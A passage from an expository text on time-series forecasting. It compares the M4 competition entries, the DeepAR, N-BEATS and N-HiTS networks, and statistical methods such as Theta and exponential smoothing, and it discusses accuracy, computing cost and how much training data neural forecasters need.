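Learning in logarithms made the forecasts slightly too high on average, so Smyl's training objective penalised forecasts above the actual value a little more than forecasts below it. He also added a penalty for abrupt changes in the growth of the level. This kept the level smooth, so the network concentrated on the trend instead of fitting spurious seasonal patterns. He thought the entry might not have won without this penalty.

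Smyl averaged his submitted forecasts over six to nine training runs, each with different random starting weights, and over the last four or five passes of each run. For monthly and quarterly data, each run split the series into two halves and trained a separate model on each half. For yearly data, he trained five models at once. After each pass, the program assigned every series to the four models that had best forecast its past values. Training continued until the error on held-back data began to rise.

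His earlier work suggests that neither a larger network nor exponential smoothing alone would have been enough. On the M3 data, his neural networks had beaten classical methods on the yearly series but not on the monthly ones, and his statistical models had beaten his networks in every category. He thought non-recurrent layers would have made the M4 entry clearly worse, but the non-recurrent network of Oreshkin and colleagues scored 0.795 on M4 in 2019, which weakens that view.

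### The runner-up

The second-placed entry used machine learning to weight several standard forecasts. In the training phase described in *FFORMA*, Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2018) computed features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and held back the end of its history. They then forecast the held-back part with each method in a pool. The organisers counted seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method in the pool.

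A set of gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, then learned to turn features into weights. The trees give each method m a score p(m) for the series, and an exponential formula turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

w(m) = exp(p(m)) / Σ exp(p(k)), summed over all methods k in the pool

Training chooses the trees that minimise the sum, over all series and methods, of each method's weight multiplied by its error on the held-back values. In the second phase, the program computes the features of a new series, uses the trees to find the weights, and takes the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.

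The absolute error of an average forecast is never larger than the average absolute error of the individual forecasts, and it is smaller when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If the actual value is 100 and two methods forecast 104 and 98, their errors are 4 and 2, but the average forecast of 101 has an error of only 1. Combining forecasts therefore helps even if the weights are imperfect, as long as the pool contains methods that make different mistakes.

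The trees use the whole collection only to learn which method suits which kind of series. The forecasts come almost entirely from models fitted to one series at a time. This approach needs far less from the data than a shared forecasting network does. It worked about as well as Smyl's hybrid on quarterly series, but slightly worse than the best statistical entry on yearly series, whose short histories make their features hard to measure.

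Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, later improved on the method by generating the features automatically and using a more varied pool. Their comparison was not blind, because the organisers had released the held-out values on 4 July 2018, according to the University of Nicosia, and anyone designing a method after that date could check it against them. The same applies to every other M4 score since the competition.

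### Frequency and horizon

Smyl's advantage over the best statistical entry was larger at higher frequencies. His OWA was 1% lower on yearly series, 6% lower on quarterly ones and 8% lower on monthly ones. The pattern is much the same against the simple half-trend method of Castle and colleagues, with Smyl's sMAPE 3%, 4% and 8% lower. Longer histories may be part of the reason, as the average monthly series has seven times as many observations as the average yearly one. But there are also twice as many monthly series as yearly ones, and most have a seasonal pattern that a shared method can learn to handle, so we can't separate these explanations using the M4 results.

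Nearly all methods did best on yearly data relative to Naive2, which might suggest that sophisticated methods are especially useful at long horizons. Growth explains much of it. Suppose a series grows by μ a year on average, with independent yearly shocks of standard deviation σ, both measured in logarithms. After h years, the last-value forecast has a mean squared error of hσ² + h²μ², while a forecast that includes the correct average growth has only hσ². The error ratio is

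1 / √(1 + hμ²/σ²)

Castle and colleagues found that simulated series with average growth of about 3% and shocks of about 6% resemble M4's yearly data. For such series, the ratio is 0.89 after one year, 0.85 after 18 months, 0.82 after two years and 0.63 after six. A forecaster who added only the right growth rate would therefore look much better at the yearly horizon than at the monthly one, without predicting any of the shocks.

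This calculation assumes that the growth rate is known, but in practice it must be estimated from a short history. In another simulation, Castle and colleagues changed the average growth rate and kept the shocks the same. Their best method's sMAPE was 4% lower than Theta's with 1% growth and 34% lower with 5% growth. Most of the possible improvement on such data comes from handling the trend well.

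The forecast horizon also affects which adjustments help. The method that Castle and colleagues entered in M4 averages two simple forecasts, treats the result as if it were real data and fits a richer autoregressive model to the extended series. This adjustment improved average accuracy on seasonal data but made the first few forecasts worse, so after the competition they halved it for the first two periods.

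Old observations added little. Smyl cut long series to their most recent values, and increased the maximum length until accuracy in his own tests stopped improving. He ended up with 272 months, 174 quarters and 72 years. Castle and colleagues found something similar in simulated yearly series with occasional large shocks. Their method had a sMAPE of 13.9 with 28 observations. With 250 observations, it scored 14.0 if it used only the last 40 and 22.5 if it used them all. For this kind of series, a longer history can make a local model's forecast worse. A global model can get more training data from other series instead.

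### Macroeconomic and financial series

Oreshkin and colleagues report their network's sMAPE for each domain together with the difference from Smyl's, so his errors can be worked out.

| sMAPE of Smyl's entry | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic | 13.71 | 9.29 | 12.48 | 2.55 |
| Finance | 14.08 | 11.07 | 13.73 | 3.57 |
| All domains | 13.18 | 9.68 | 12.13 | 3.17 |

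Forecast errors for macroeconomic series were about as large as for the average M4 series, and errors for financial series were larger at every frequency shown. These are absolute errors, though, and a volatile series has a large error even with the best possible forecast. Comparing the errors in each domain with those of Naive2 would better show how predictable the domain is.

Smyl's winning entry did badly on daily data, the closest M4 comes to financial markets. Its daily sMAPE of 3.17 was worse than the 3.05 of the simple method Castle and colleagues entered. It probably did no better than repeating the last value either, since that forecast is so hard to beat on daily data. Smyl had concentrated on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which decide the ranking, but he confirmed afterwards that the weakness on daily and weekly data was real. The smoothing weights were changing too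 slowly during training, and tripling their step size brought the accuracy up to the level of the best benchmarks.

Financial data can't fully explain the daily results, because only 37% of the daily series (1,559 of 4,227) come from the finance domain. Smyl's errors were still larger on the financial daily series than on the microeconomic ones, 3.57 against 2.67, although this difference reflects volatility as well as predictability. The daily results are consistent with the view that market prices are close to random walks, but they can't show whether it is correct, because M4 doesn't identify which series are prices or exchange rates.

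### Criticisms

Practitioners questioned whether M4 resembled the forecasting that companies do. Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, praised the open sharing of data and solutions but saw differences from practical work. Only 5,000 of the 100,000 series were weekly, daily or hourly, although businesses often forecast at these frequencies. Entrants also had no explanatory variables, such as prices or promotions, and no information about how the series related to each other.

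The organisers accepted both points, and the University of Nicosia promised that M5 would include explanatory variables. The first complaint matters less for macroeconomic forecasting, because national statistics are mostly monthly or quarterly and M4 has 15,331 macroeconomic series at those frequencies. According to Oreshkin and colleagues, 94% of M4's monthly series are smooth by a standard classification of how much their values vary, and none contains zeros, which are common in retail sales of single products.

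The lack of other variables is a more serious limitation for economists. Because the series are anonymous and end at unknown dates, nobody could match inflation with unemployment or interest rates over the same period. Castle and colleagues point out that this ruled out models of several variables, including factor models. M4 therefore can't show whether a neural network that uses many economic indicators would beat a Bayesian VAR, or whether either would beat a model of a single series.

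The implications for machine learning are also disputed. The organisers concluded that combinations and hybrids were the way forward and that pure machine learning performed poorly. But the second conclusion rests on six entries, and the winner relied heavily on a neural network. According to the University of Nicosia, combinations were also the most common type of entry in the competition's first weeks, so their dominance among the top 17 partly reflects how many were submitted.

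Entrants who tested the same models separately and together provide stronger evidence for combining models. Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020), in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, took the median of four automatic statistical forecasts and came sixth. The four methods were ARIMA, ordinary exponential smoothing with automatically chosen components, a version of exponential smoothing that can produce curved trends, and a version of Theta that adjusts to each series. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two.

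The individual methods had larger sMAPEs than the median forecast, by the following percentages:

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 12.3% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Exponential smoothing with curved trends | 10.8% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| ARIMA | 11.0% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Theta, adjusted to each series | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 2.6% |

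Using the mean instead of the median raised the overall sMAPE by only 0.3%, so the gain comes almost entirely from combining. Petropoulos and Svetunkov attribute the gain to the variety of the four methods. When one method projects a trend in the wrong direction, the others offset it. Fiorucci and Louzada came fifth with a weighted average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, described in *GROEC* (2020), that gave more weight to methods with smaller past errors.

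The median finished sixth, so its OWA was between the third entry's 0.841 and the eighth's 0.861. Smyl's 0.821 was 2% to 5% lower, which is a real gain over 100,000 series but smaller than his 9.4% lead over Comb suggests. The median also takes only about four seconds to compute on a laptop for 20 years of monthly data. An economist with one series can use it without first training a model on thousands of others, as Smyl's network required.

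## DeepAR, N-BEATS and N-HiTS: how they work and when they beat statistical models

Smyl's winning M4 entry used a different network design for each frequency and separate smoothing parameters for every series, so adapting it to other data takes work. A forecaster can train more general networks on any large collection of series. Three of the best known are DeepAR (2017), N-BEATS (2019) and N-HiTS (2022), all of which are global models.

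### DeepAR

Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) developed DeepAR to forecast demand for hundreds of thousands of Amazon products. A retailer deciding how much to stock needs to know how high demand could go as well as its most likely level, so DeepAR forecasts a probability distribution for each future period.

The network moves through a series one period at a time. It keeps a state u, a list of numbers that summarises the past, and updates it each period:

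u(t) = g(u(t−1), y(t−1)/v, x(t))

Here g is a stack of LSTM layers, y(t−1) is the previous value of the series, and x(t) is information known in advance, such as the month of the year. The scale v is 1 plus the average of the series over the input window. Dividing by v lets the same weights work for products that sell two units a month and products that sell thousands.

DeepAR then turns the state into the parameters of a distribution. For a normal distribution these are the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

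μ(t) = v × (w₁·u(t) + b₁)

σ(t) = v × log(1 + exp(w₂·u(t) + b₂))

The terms w₁·u(t) and w₂·u(t) are weighted sums of the numbers in the state, and the second formula keeps σ positive. For sales counts, DeepAR instead uses a negative binomial distribution with variance μ + αμ², and the network also outputs α.

Training adjusts the weights to make the observed values as likely as possible under the forecast distributions. With a normal distribution, each observation adds this to the score:

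−½ log(2πσ²) − (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

If the actual value is 4 away from the forecast mean, the score is −8.9 when σ is 1, −2.8 when σ is 4 and −3.9 when σ is 20. The network therefore scores best when σ matches the typical size of its errors.

Salinas and colleagues cut each series into many training windows. Some windows start before the series does, with zeros in the missing periods, so that the network also learns how new products behave. They sampled windows in proportion to v, the series' scale factor, because a few products account for most sales. This weighting makes less sense for economic series, whose units are arbitrary.

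To forecast, DeepAR runs the network through the known history and draws a random value from the distribution for the next period. It feeds this value back in as if it had been observed, draws a value for the following period, and repeats this to the end of the horizon. Each run produces one possible future path. The DeepAR paper uses 200 paths per series to estimate the median and other quantiles.

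If the network had learned that each value equals the previous one plus a shock with a standard deviation of 2, the paths would spread out like a random walk. After nine months their standard deviation would be 2 × √9 = 6, and their median would be close to the last observed value. DeepAR can therefore reproduce the last-value forecast, but it has to learn this from the data.

Sampled paths also give a forecast for totals, such as sales over a whole quarter. Shuffling the draws within each period, which removes the correlation between periods, raised the error of the 90% quantile for a nine-week total by 10%.

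One test of DeepAR used short monthly sales series for 1,046 car parts, with 42 months for training and eight to forecast. DeepAR's errors, averaged over several quantile measures, were 6% lower than those of the best earlier method, an autoregression designed for counts, and 24% lower than those of automatically selected exponential smoothing. However, its median forecasts for individual months were no better than the autoregression's. On weekly sales of about 535,000 Amazon products, DeepAR's errors were 15% lower than the best earlier method's. These series are irregular counts that exponential smoothing handles badly, so the results don't tell us much about smoother macroeconomic data.

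### N-BEATS

Oreshkin and colleagues designed N-BEATS to test whether a network with no components specific to time series could beat statistical methods. It takes the last n values of a series and returns point forecasts for all H future periods at once, without recurrence. The input is two to seven times as long as the horizon, or 36 to 126 months when H is 18.

The network is a chain of blocks, and each block does three things with its input x:

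1. Four ordinary layers transform x. Each computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero: r₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), and so on up to r₄.
2. Two further weighted sums turn r₄ into two sets of coefficients, θᵇ = Wᵇr₄ and θᶠ = Wᶠr₄.
3. The coefficients combine fixed or learned patterns into a reconstruction of the input, x̂ = Vᵇθᵇ, called the backcast, and a partial forecast, ŷ = Vᶠθᶠ. Each column of V is one pattern over time.

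The blocks are linked by two rules. Each block's backcast is subtracted from its input before the next block receives it, and the final forecast is the sum of all the partial forecasts:

x(k+1) = x(k) − x̂(k)

F = ŷ(1) + ŷ(2) + … + ŷ(K)

Suppose the input is 103, 99, 107, 103. A first block might reconstruct the trend 100, 102, 104, 106 and forecast 108 and 110. The second block then receives the remainder, which is +3, −3, +3, −3, and forecasts +3 and −3. The final forecasts are the sums, 111 and 107.

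The generic version of N-BEATS has 30 blocks with 512 units per layer and learns its own patterns V. With 36 months of input, it has about 24 million weights, while all of M4's monthly series together have only about 11 million observations.

The interpretable version has two stacks of three blocks. The first stack can only produce smooth trends, because its patterns are the terms of a quadratic:

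ŷ(h) = θ₀ + θ₁τ + θ₂τ², with τ = (h−1)/H

The second stack produces seasonal movements from waves:

ŷ(h) = Σ [cᵢ cos(2πiτ) + dᵢ sin(2πiτ)], summed over i = 0, …, H/2 − 1

A forecaster can plot the outputs of the trend and seasonal stacks separately, as with a traditional split into trend and season. However, the seasonal stack can also produce movements that are not seasonal. For an 18-month horizon, its waves repeat every 18, 9, 6, 4.5 and fewer months. None has a 12-month period, and together they can reproduce almost any 18-month pattern.

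In N-BEATS, the links between blocks matter more than the depth of the network. In the N-BEATS paper's tests on M4, a generic network with neither backcast subtraction nor partial forecasts had an OWA of 1.030, worse than Naive2, while the full design had 0.803. Removing only one kind of link raised the OWA to between 0.811 and 0.822. Going from one block to 30 lowered the sMAPE on validation data by only 2%, from 11.15 to 10.94.

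Oreshkin and colleagues trained one set of networks for each M4 frequency. Each training step used 1,024 randomly chosen series, and the network forecast from a random recent date in each. For yearly, quarterly and monthly data, the dates came from the last 1.5 horizons of the history, which is the last 27 months for monthly series. The networks received unscaled values, but training used relative errors such as sMAPE, so series with large values did not dominate.

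The published N-BEATS forecasts are medians over an ensemble of 180 networks, one for each combination of three error measures, six input lengths and ten random starting points. In the paper's experiments, averaging prevented overfitting better than the usual penalties on individual networks, and adding those penalties made the ensemble worse. An ensemble of 18 generic networks scored 0.803 on M4 and one of 180 scored 0.797, so most of the benefit comes from the first few networks.

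### N-BEATS on the M4 series

The table shows OWA by frequency. The combined version pools the generic and interpretable ensembles.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly, daily and hourly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best statistical entry | 0.788 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.861 |
| M4 winner (Smyl) | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS, generic | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.797 |
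| N-BEATS, interpretable | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.798 |
| N-BEATS, combined | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.795 |

Combined N-BEATS had an OWA 8% lower than the best statistical entry's and 3% lower than Smyl's. The gain over the statistical entry was 4% on yearly, 11% on quarterly and 10% on monthly series. The gain over Smyl was 3% on yearly, 6% on quarterly, 2% on monthly, and 9% on weekly, daily and hourly series. The generic network had no built-in trend or seasonality, so the result contradicts the M4 organisers' conclusion that pure machine learning forecasts poorly.

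N-BEATS had a lower sMAPE than Smyl's entry on yearly macroeconomic series (13.33 against 13.71) and quarterly ones (8.58 against 9.29), but a slightly higher one on the 10,016 monthly macroeconomic series (12.57 against 12.48). It was also worse on monthly microeconomic series. On financial series it was 2% to 3% better at all three frequencies.

N-BEATS did not compete in M4, and the test values were already public when its paper came out. Its developers chose the network's settings using the last part of each training history, which is good practice. But the paper also compares network designs and ensemble sizes on the test set itself, so we can't treat its 0.795 as a blind result like Smyl's 0.821.

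The same basic design also did well on other data, which makes it less likely that it was merely tuned to M4. On M3, the combined version had an sMAPE of 12.37, against 13.01 for Theta. On 1,311 tourism series, its average percentage error was 18.52, against 19.35 for the best earlier method. The test values for both datasets were also public, though.

### N-HiTS

A network that returns all H forecasts separately needs more outputs as the horizon grows, and its forecasts can jump around from one period to the next. *N-HiTS* (Challu, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) changes the N-BEATS block in two ways to address these problems.

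The first change is a pooling step at the start of each block, which replaces each group of k neighbouring input values with the largest of them. With k = 3, an input of 4, 7, 5, 6, 9, 8 becomes 7, 9, and a history of 126 months becomes 42 numbers. A large k removes rapid movements, so the block can only respond to slow ones.

The other change is to the output. A block returns r × H coefficients, rounded up, where r is less than 1, and fills in the periods between them with straight lines. For a period τ between two coefficients at t₁ and t₂, the forecast is

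g(τ) = θ(t₁) + (τ − t₁) × (θ(t₂) − θ(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

If the horizon H is 18 months and r is 1/6, the block returns three coefficients instead of 18. If two neighbouring coefficients are six months apart and equal 10 and 16, linear interpolation gives a forecast of 13 for the month halfway between them.

The early blocks use a large k and a small r, so they forecast the slow movements. Later blocks use a smaller k and a larger r to add detail. As in N-BEATS, each block passes on what remains of the input after subtracting its backcast, and the partial forecasts add up to the final one. Challu and colleagues found that forecasting the slow movements first worked best.

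N-HiTS has 54% as many parameters as N-BEATS and trains 1.26 times as fast. The next table compares its mean squared error, averaged over five datasets, with that of the same network without the two changes.

| Horizon (periods) | 96 | 192 | 336 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pooling or interpolation | 0.196 | 0.263 | 0.346 | 0.548 |
| N-HiTS | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.315 | 0.484 |
| Reduction in error | 1% | 5% | 9% | 12% |

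The gain grows with the horizon, and there is almost none at 96 periods. Forecasts of monthly economic series rarely go beyond 24 periods, and M4's went only to 18, so interpolation offers little benefit there. Most of the datasets are also long series of frequent measurements, such as electricity use, traffic and weather. One contains daily exchange rates, but the paper includes no last-value forecast for comparison.

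### Networks against statistical models on M3

The M3 series are closer to the data economists use. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, went back to them after critics of the 2018 comparison complained that it had left out recent deep-learning methods. They tested four global networks from GluonTS, Amazon's open-source forecasting toolkit:

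- DeepAR.
- A feed-forward network, which passes the recent values through ordinary layers and returns the whole horizon.
- A transformer.
- WaveNet, a network for generating audio that combines past values at increasingly wide spacings.

They chose each network's settings on the last horizon of the training data, then trained 50 copies of each network from different random starting points and took the median forecast. The results for "DeepAR" are therefore those of an ensemble, and a single copy would probably have done worse. A larger ensemble took the median of all 200 networks. The main benchmark was the median of two automatic statistical methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, fitted to each series separately.

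The table gives sMAPE for all 3,003 series. "Refined Theta" is a 2019 hybrid of Theta with smoothed data and reduced seasonal factors.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 17.88 | 9.95 | 16.89 | 15.46 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 8.96 | 13.89 | 13.05 |
| Refined Theta | 16.39 | 8.98 | 13.43 | 12.71 |
| ARIMA and exponential smoothing | 16.49 | 9.50 | 13.83 | 13.04 |
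| DeepAR | 15.42 | 9.00 | 13.64 | 12.71 |
| Feed-forward network | 16.55 | 9.15 | 14.36 | 13.37 |
| Transformer | 16.38 | 9.23 | 14.45 | 13.42 |
| WaveNet | 18.36 | 13.62 | 13.84 | 13.96 |
| All 200 networks | 15.29 | 8.79 | 13.07 | 12.27 |
| N-BEATS, combined | 15.93 | 8.84 | 13.11 | 12.37 |

The ensemble of 200 networks had an error 6% lower than the statistical pair's. DeepAR was the only one of the four network types to beat the pair overall, by 2.5%, and it tied with refined Theta. The other three did worse than both the pair and Theta.

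The size of the ensemble's lead depends on the benchmark. On quarterly series it was 7.5% against the statistical pair but only 2% against Theta, because the pair did badly on those series. Over all data, the lead against refined Theta was 3.5%. The networks had a clearer advantage on yearly series, even though these have the shortest histories in M3. There the ensemble's error was 7% lower than that of either the statistical pair or refined Theta.

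Makridakis and colleagues repeated the test at two forecast dates that did not overlap, and the ensemble again led the pair by about 7%. The M3 series also cover different dates, so a single economic episode is unlikely to have decided the ranking. But if the histories end at different times, the global networks may have learned from events that happened after some of them ended, the problem that Castle and colleagues raised about M4.

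Training on many series was not enough by itself. A single linear regression fitted to all the series of each frequency did worse than Naive2 on quarterly and monthly data, with sMAPEs of 17.52 and 17.57, because one set of linear coefficients could not handle the different seasonal patterns. The networks could handle them, but classical models also handle seasonality well. Relating each ensemble's errors to features of the series showed that the networks did relatively better on noisy and trending series, while the pair of statistical models did so on seasonal ones.

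### Short and long horizons

The 2022 study also used the 1,045 long monthly series from the 2018 comparison. The next table shows sMAPE by the number of months ahead. The Bayesian neural network, which learned from one series at a time, was the best machine-learning method in the 2018 comparison.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | Average over all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 10.65 | 9.10 | 11.55 | 10.78 | 12.38 | 16.56 | 12.71 |
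| ARIMA and exponential smoothing | 7.91 | 7.83 | 9.28 | 9.45 | 10.73 | 15.07 | 10.97 |
| Bayesian neural network (local) | 7.92 | 8.37 | 9.46 | 10.39 | 13.03 | 16.82 | 12.09 |
| DeepAR | 8.05 | 8.12 | 9.76 | 9.78 | 10.91 | 15.16 | 11.25 |
| Feed-forward network | 10.35 | 9.37 | 10.41 | 9.86 | 11.91 | 14.08 | 11.51 |
| All 200 networks | 8.55 | 8.00 | 9.41 | 8.87 | 10.06 | 13.81 | 10.41 |

One month ahead, the 200 networks had an error 8% higher than the statistical pair's. They became more accurate than the pair at the fourth month, and at the eighteenth their error was 8% lower. On the full set of 3,003 series, the networks and the pair were equally accurate one period ahead, and the networks' error was 10% lower at 18 periods. The local neural network matched the statistical methods in the first month but was worse than Naive2 by the twelfth.

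None of the four network types beat the statistical pair's average on these monthly series. Theta would have been a stronger benchmark than the pair. Its three six-month results in the 2018 study average 10.89 on the same series, which reduces the networks' lead from 5% to 4%.

Makridakis and colleagues think the crossover comes from the error each method minimises during fitting. ARIMA and exponential smoothing are fitted to forecast one period ahead, while a network that forecasts all 18 months at once has to divide its capacity among them. To test this, they fitted Holt's method to the monthly series twice, first minimising the one-month error and then the average error over 18 months. The one-month version was better at short horizons and the 18-month version at long ones.

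Some of the networks' advantage at long horizons therefore comes from the training target, and a statistical model could use the same target. As expected, DeepAR, which learns to predict one period at a time, was the best of the four in the first month. WaveNet also predicts one period at a time, but its first-month error was 10.06, almost as high as Naive2's, so the explanation doesn't fit every network.

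The results suggest that automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing are at least as accurate as these networks for forecasting next month's value of a single monthly economic series. At a horizon of a year or more, an ensemble of global networks is a few percent more accurate on average.

### Cost and accuracy

For the 1,045 monthly series, ARIMA and exponential smoothing together took 78 minutes to fit and forecast. The 50 copies of DeepAR took 9,064 minutes, or more than six days, and were less accurate. The 200 networks took 20,680 minutes, about 14 days, and lowered the sMAPE from 10.97 to 10.41. These times exclude another 7,289 hours of computing used to choose the networks' settings.

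N-BEATS also takes a lot of computation to train. One network takes 30 minutes to two hours of GPU time to train for all of M4, so an ensemble of 180 needs 90 to 360 GPU hours.

Much of this computing adds little accuracy. Makridakis and colleagues found that about 75 randomly chosen networks were almost as accurate as all 200. On the full M3 data, the median of just DeepAR and the feed-forward network scored 12.25, against 12.27 for all four types. A forecaster could not have known beforehand which pair would be best, but all six pairs beat the statistical benchmark, by between 0.4% and 6%. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) similarly finds that in demand forecasting, ensembles of two or three models are often nearly as accurate as larger ones.

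Computing time matters most to a business that updates millions of forecasts every night. A central bank that forecasts a few dozen series each quarter could let the computation run for two weeks. Its main difficulty would be finding thousands of similar series to train on and choosing the networks' settings.

### Later comparisons

The statistical benchmark in the 2022 study combined only two methods. Nixtla, a forecasting-software company whose staff co-wrote the N-HiTS paper, repeated the M3 comparison using the median forecast of four automatically tuned statistical methods. This is essentially the combination that Petropoulos and Svetunkov entered in M4. It ran in minutes, and its sMAPE was similar to DeepAR's and about 0.4 points higher than that of the ensemble of 200 networks. On M3, a good statistical ensemble can therefore match a single type of network but not a large, varied ensemble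 of networks.

In *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024) tested N-HiTS on 99,140 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from M3, M4 and tourism data. They trained one network per dataset and frequency with the default settings and no ensemble. They compared it with six classical methods, including automatically tuned ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, but not with a combination of them. Almost 96% of the series come from M4, so the results mostly describe that dataset.

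N-HiTS had the lowest average sMAPE overall and at each of the three frequencies, though its advantage was smallest on yearly data. It was about as accurate as Theta and exponential smoothing one period ahead, and more accurate than all the classical methods at the last period of the horizon. The 2022 study showed the same pattern with a different network and far fewer series.

But N-HiTS beat Theta on only about half of the individual series. Its average error was lower, so it must have won by larger margins than it lost by. Consistent with this, its errors on its worst 5% of series were smaller than the classical methods' errors on their worst 5%. This helps someone who forecasts thousands of series. For a single series, N-HiTS is about as likely to lose to Theta as to beat it, although it offers some protection against very large errors.

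The advantage also shrank on hard problems. Cerqueira and colleagues found that N-HiTS was only slightly ahead on the 5% of series where the seasonal naive forecast did worst. They also found that exponential smoothing had a lower average error than N-HiTS on surprising observations, meaning those outside the seasonal naive method's 99% prediction interval.

*ModelRadar* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to 24 methods, including several other networks, and again finds N-HiTS the most accurate overall. The other neural networks also beat classical methods only when forecasting several periods ahead, and Theta and exponential smoothing again handled anomalies better. This puts neural networks at a disadvantage in economic forecasting, because recessions and financial crises produce anomalies.

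## How much training data a neural forecaster needs

The neural networks that beat statistical models on M3 and M4 were trained on thousands of series. Economists often care about only a handful and cannot collect more history for them, so they need to know how many observations a network requires and when data from other series can make up for a shortage.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the next value of a series is y = f + e, where f is the part that depends on the past and e is a shock with variance σ². A model estimates f from a limited sample and gives the forecast F. Write E[·] for the average over all the samples the forecaster might have had. The expected squared error then splits into three parts:

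E[(y − F)²] = σ² + (f − E[F])² + E[(F − E[F])²]

The noise σ² is the same for every model. The squared bias (f − E[F])² is the error that remains when a model's form cannot represent f, however much data it has. The variance E[(F − E[F])²] is how much the forecast varies from sample to sample. Flexible models have less bias but more variance. With T observations, each estimated coefficient adds about σ²/T to the variance, as in the ARIMA models of the first competitions.

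Take a simple model with two coefficients that misses a pattern worth a share b of the noise variance, and a regression with 40 coefficients that can represent it. Their expected squared errors are

simple: σ² × (1 + b + 2/T)

flexible: σ² × (1 + 40/T)

The flexible model is better than the simple one when the number of observations, T, is above 38/b. That threshold is 380 observations if b is 10%, and 3,800, or 317 years of monthly data, if b is 1%. On a random walk b is zero, so the flexible model is never better. The table shows the ratio of the flexible model's error to the simple model's.

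| Missed pattern, share of noise variance | 100 observations | 200 | 400 | 800 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.118 | 1.040 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.953 |
| 1% | 1.166 | 1.085 | 1.041 | 1.018 | 0.995 |
| None | 1.172 | 1.090 | 1.046 | 1.023 | 1.000 |

Even with 800 observations, about as many as most monthly US series have, the flexible model does almost equally badly on a series with a 1% pattern and on one with no pattern. A forecaster who sees it lose by 2% cannot tell whether the series is too short or has no pattern.

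These formulas don't carry over exactly to neural networks, whose variance is smaller than the number of weights suggests. Forecasters stop training early, penalise large weights and average many networks, and all three make the forecasts depend less on the particular training sample.

### What 300 months of data contain

A monthly series of 300 observations covers 25 years. If a network takes 24 months of input and forecasts the next 12, the series gives 300 − 24 − 12 + 1 = 265 training windows. Each window is 36 months long, so only eight fit into the series without overlapping.

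The useful amount of data lies between these numbers. For forecasts of the next month, each additional window contains one new shock, so 265 is a fair count. For forecasts of the change over a whole year, neighbouring windows have nearly the same outcome, and the 276 target months contain only 23 separate years. Holding back the last five years for testing leaves 205 windows, of which at most six do not overlap.

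An LSTM with one layer of 40 units and a single input has 6,720 weights, or 25 per training window, before counting the output layer. Each unit computes four weighted sums. Three control what the network keeps, adds and passes on, and the fourth computes the new information. Each sum has one weight for the input, 40 for the layer's previous outputs and one constant, so the total is 4 × 40 × 42. Simple exponential smoothing has two parameters, a smoothing weight and a starting level, and a version with a damped trend and a monthly seasonal pattern has about 17.

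Counting months can also exaggerate how much information a series contains. The United States had nine recessions between 1960 and 2020, so a network learning how unemployment moves at the start of a recession has only nine examples in those 732 months, however many units it has.

### Learning curves

Training a model on larger and larger samples and recording its error each time shows directly how much data it needs. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares did this in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), in response to the 2018 comparison in which Makridakis and colleagues found statistical methods more accurate than machine learning methods on short M3 series. They used 90 series, cut each to 1,000 observations, and began with training samples of 18 observations.

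Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares found that statistical methods forecast better on small samples. As the samples grew, machine learning overtook them one step ahead but only drew level at 18 steps. They give no exact sample size at which machine learning moves ahead. The 144 observations they mention are the length of the longest M3 series, not a threshold. They tested no neural networks, only methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees. A thousand monthly observations would cover 83 years, longer than almost any official economic series.

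Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) report learning curves for N-HiTS in *SynForecast*. They sampled 300 M4 series of one frequency, kept only the most recent part of each, and trained one network on all 300, repeating this 30 times with different samples. The benchmark was AutoETS, exponential smoothing with automatically chosen components, fitted to each series separately. The table shows MASE, using the best of three ways of training N-HiTS.

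| Frequency | Shortest history | N-HiTS | AutoETS | Ratio | N-HiTS, full history | AutoETS, full history | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 1.710 | 1.243 | 1.38 | 1.552 | 1.161 | 1.34 |
| Monthly | 36 | 1.496 | 1.152 | 1.30 | 1.178 | 0.953 | 1.24 |
| Weekly | 104 | 0.777 | 0.723 | 1.07 | 0.581 | 0.572 | 1.02 |
| Daily | 28 | 1.418 | 1.229 | 1.15 | 1.150 | 1.205 | 0.95 |

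Longer histories helped N-HiTS more than AutoETS at every frequency, but N-HiTS remained far behind AutoETS on quarterly and monthly data. Its win on daily data could have been due to chance.

The conditions in this test were not ideal for N-HiTS. Sprangers and colleagues trained it for a fixed number of steps without tuning, and its input was only as long as the horizon, which is 18 months or 8 quarters. Bias against N-HiTS is unlikely, though, since Challu helped design it. When Cerqueira and colleagues trained N-HiTS on tens of thousands of M4 series in 2024, it was more accurate than exponential smoothing. The number of series probably explains part of the difference, although the settings also differed.

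### One function for many series

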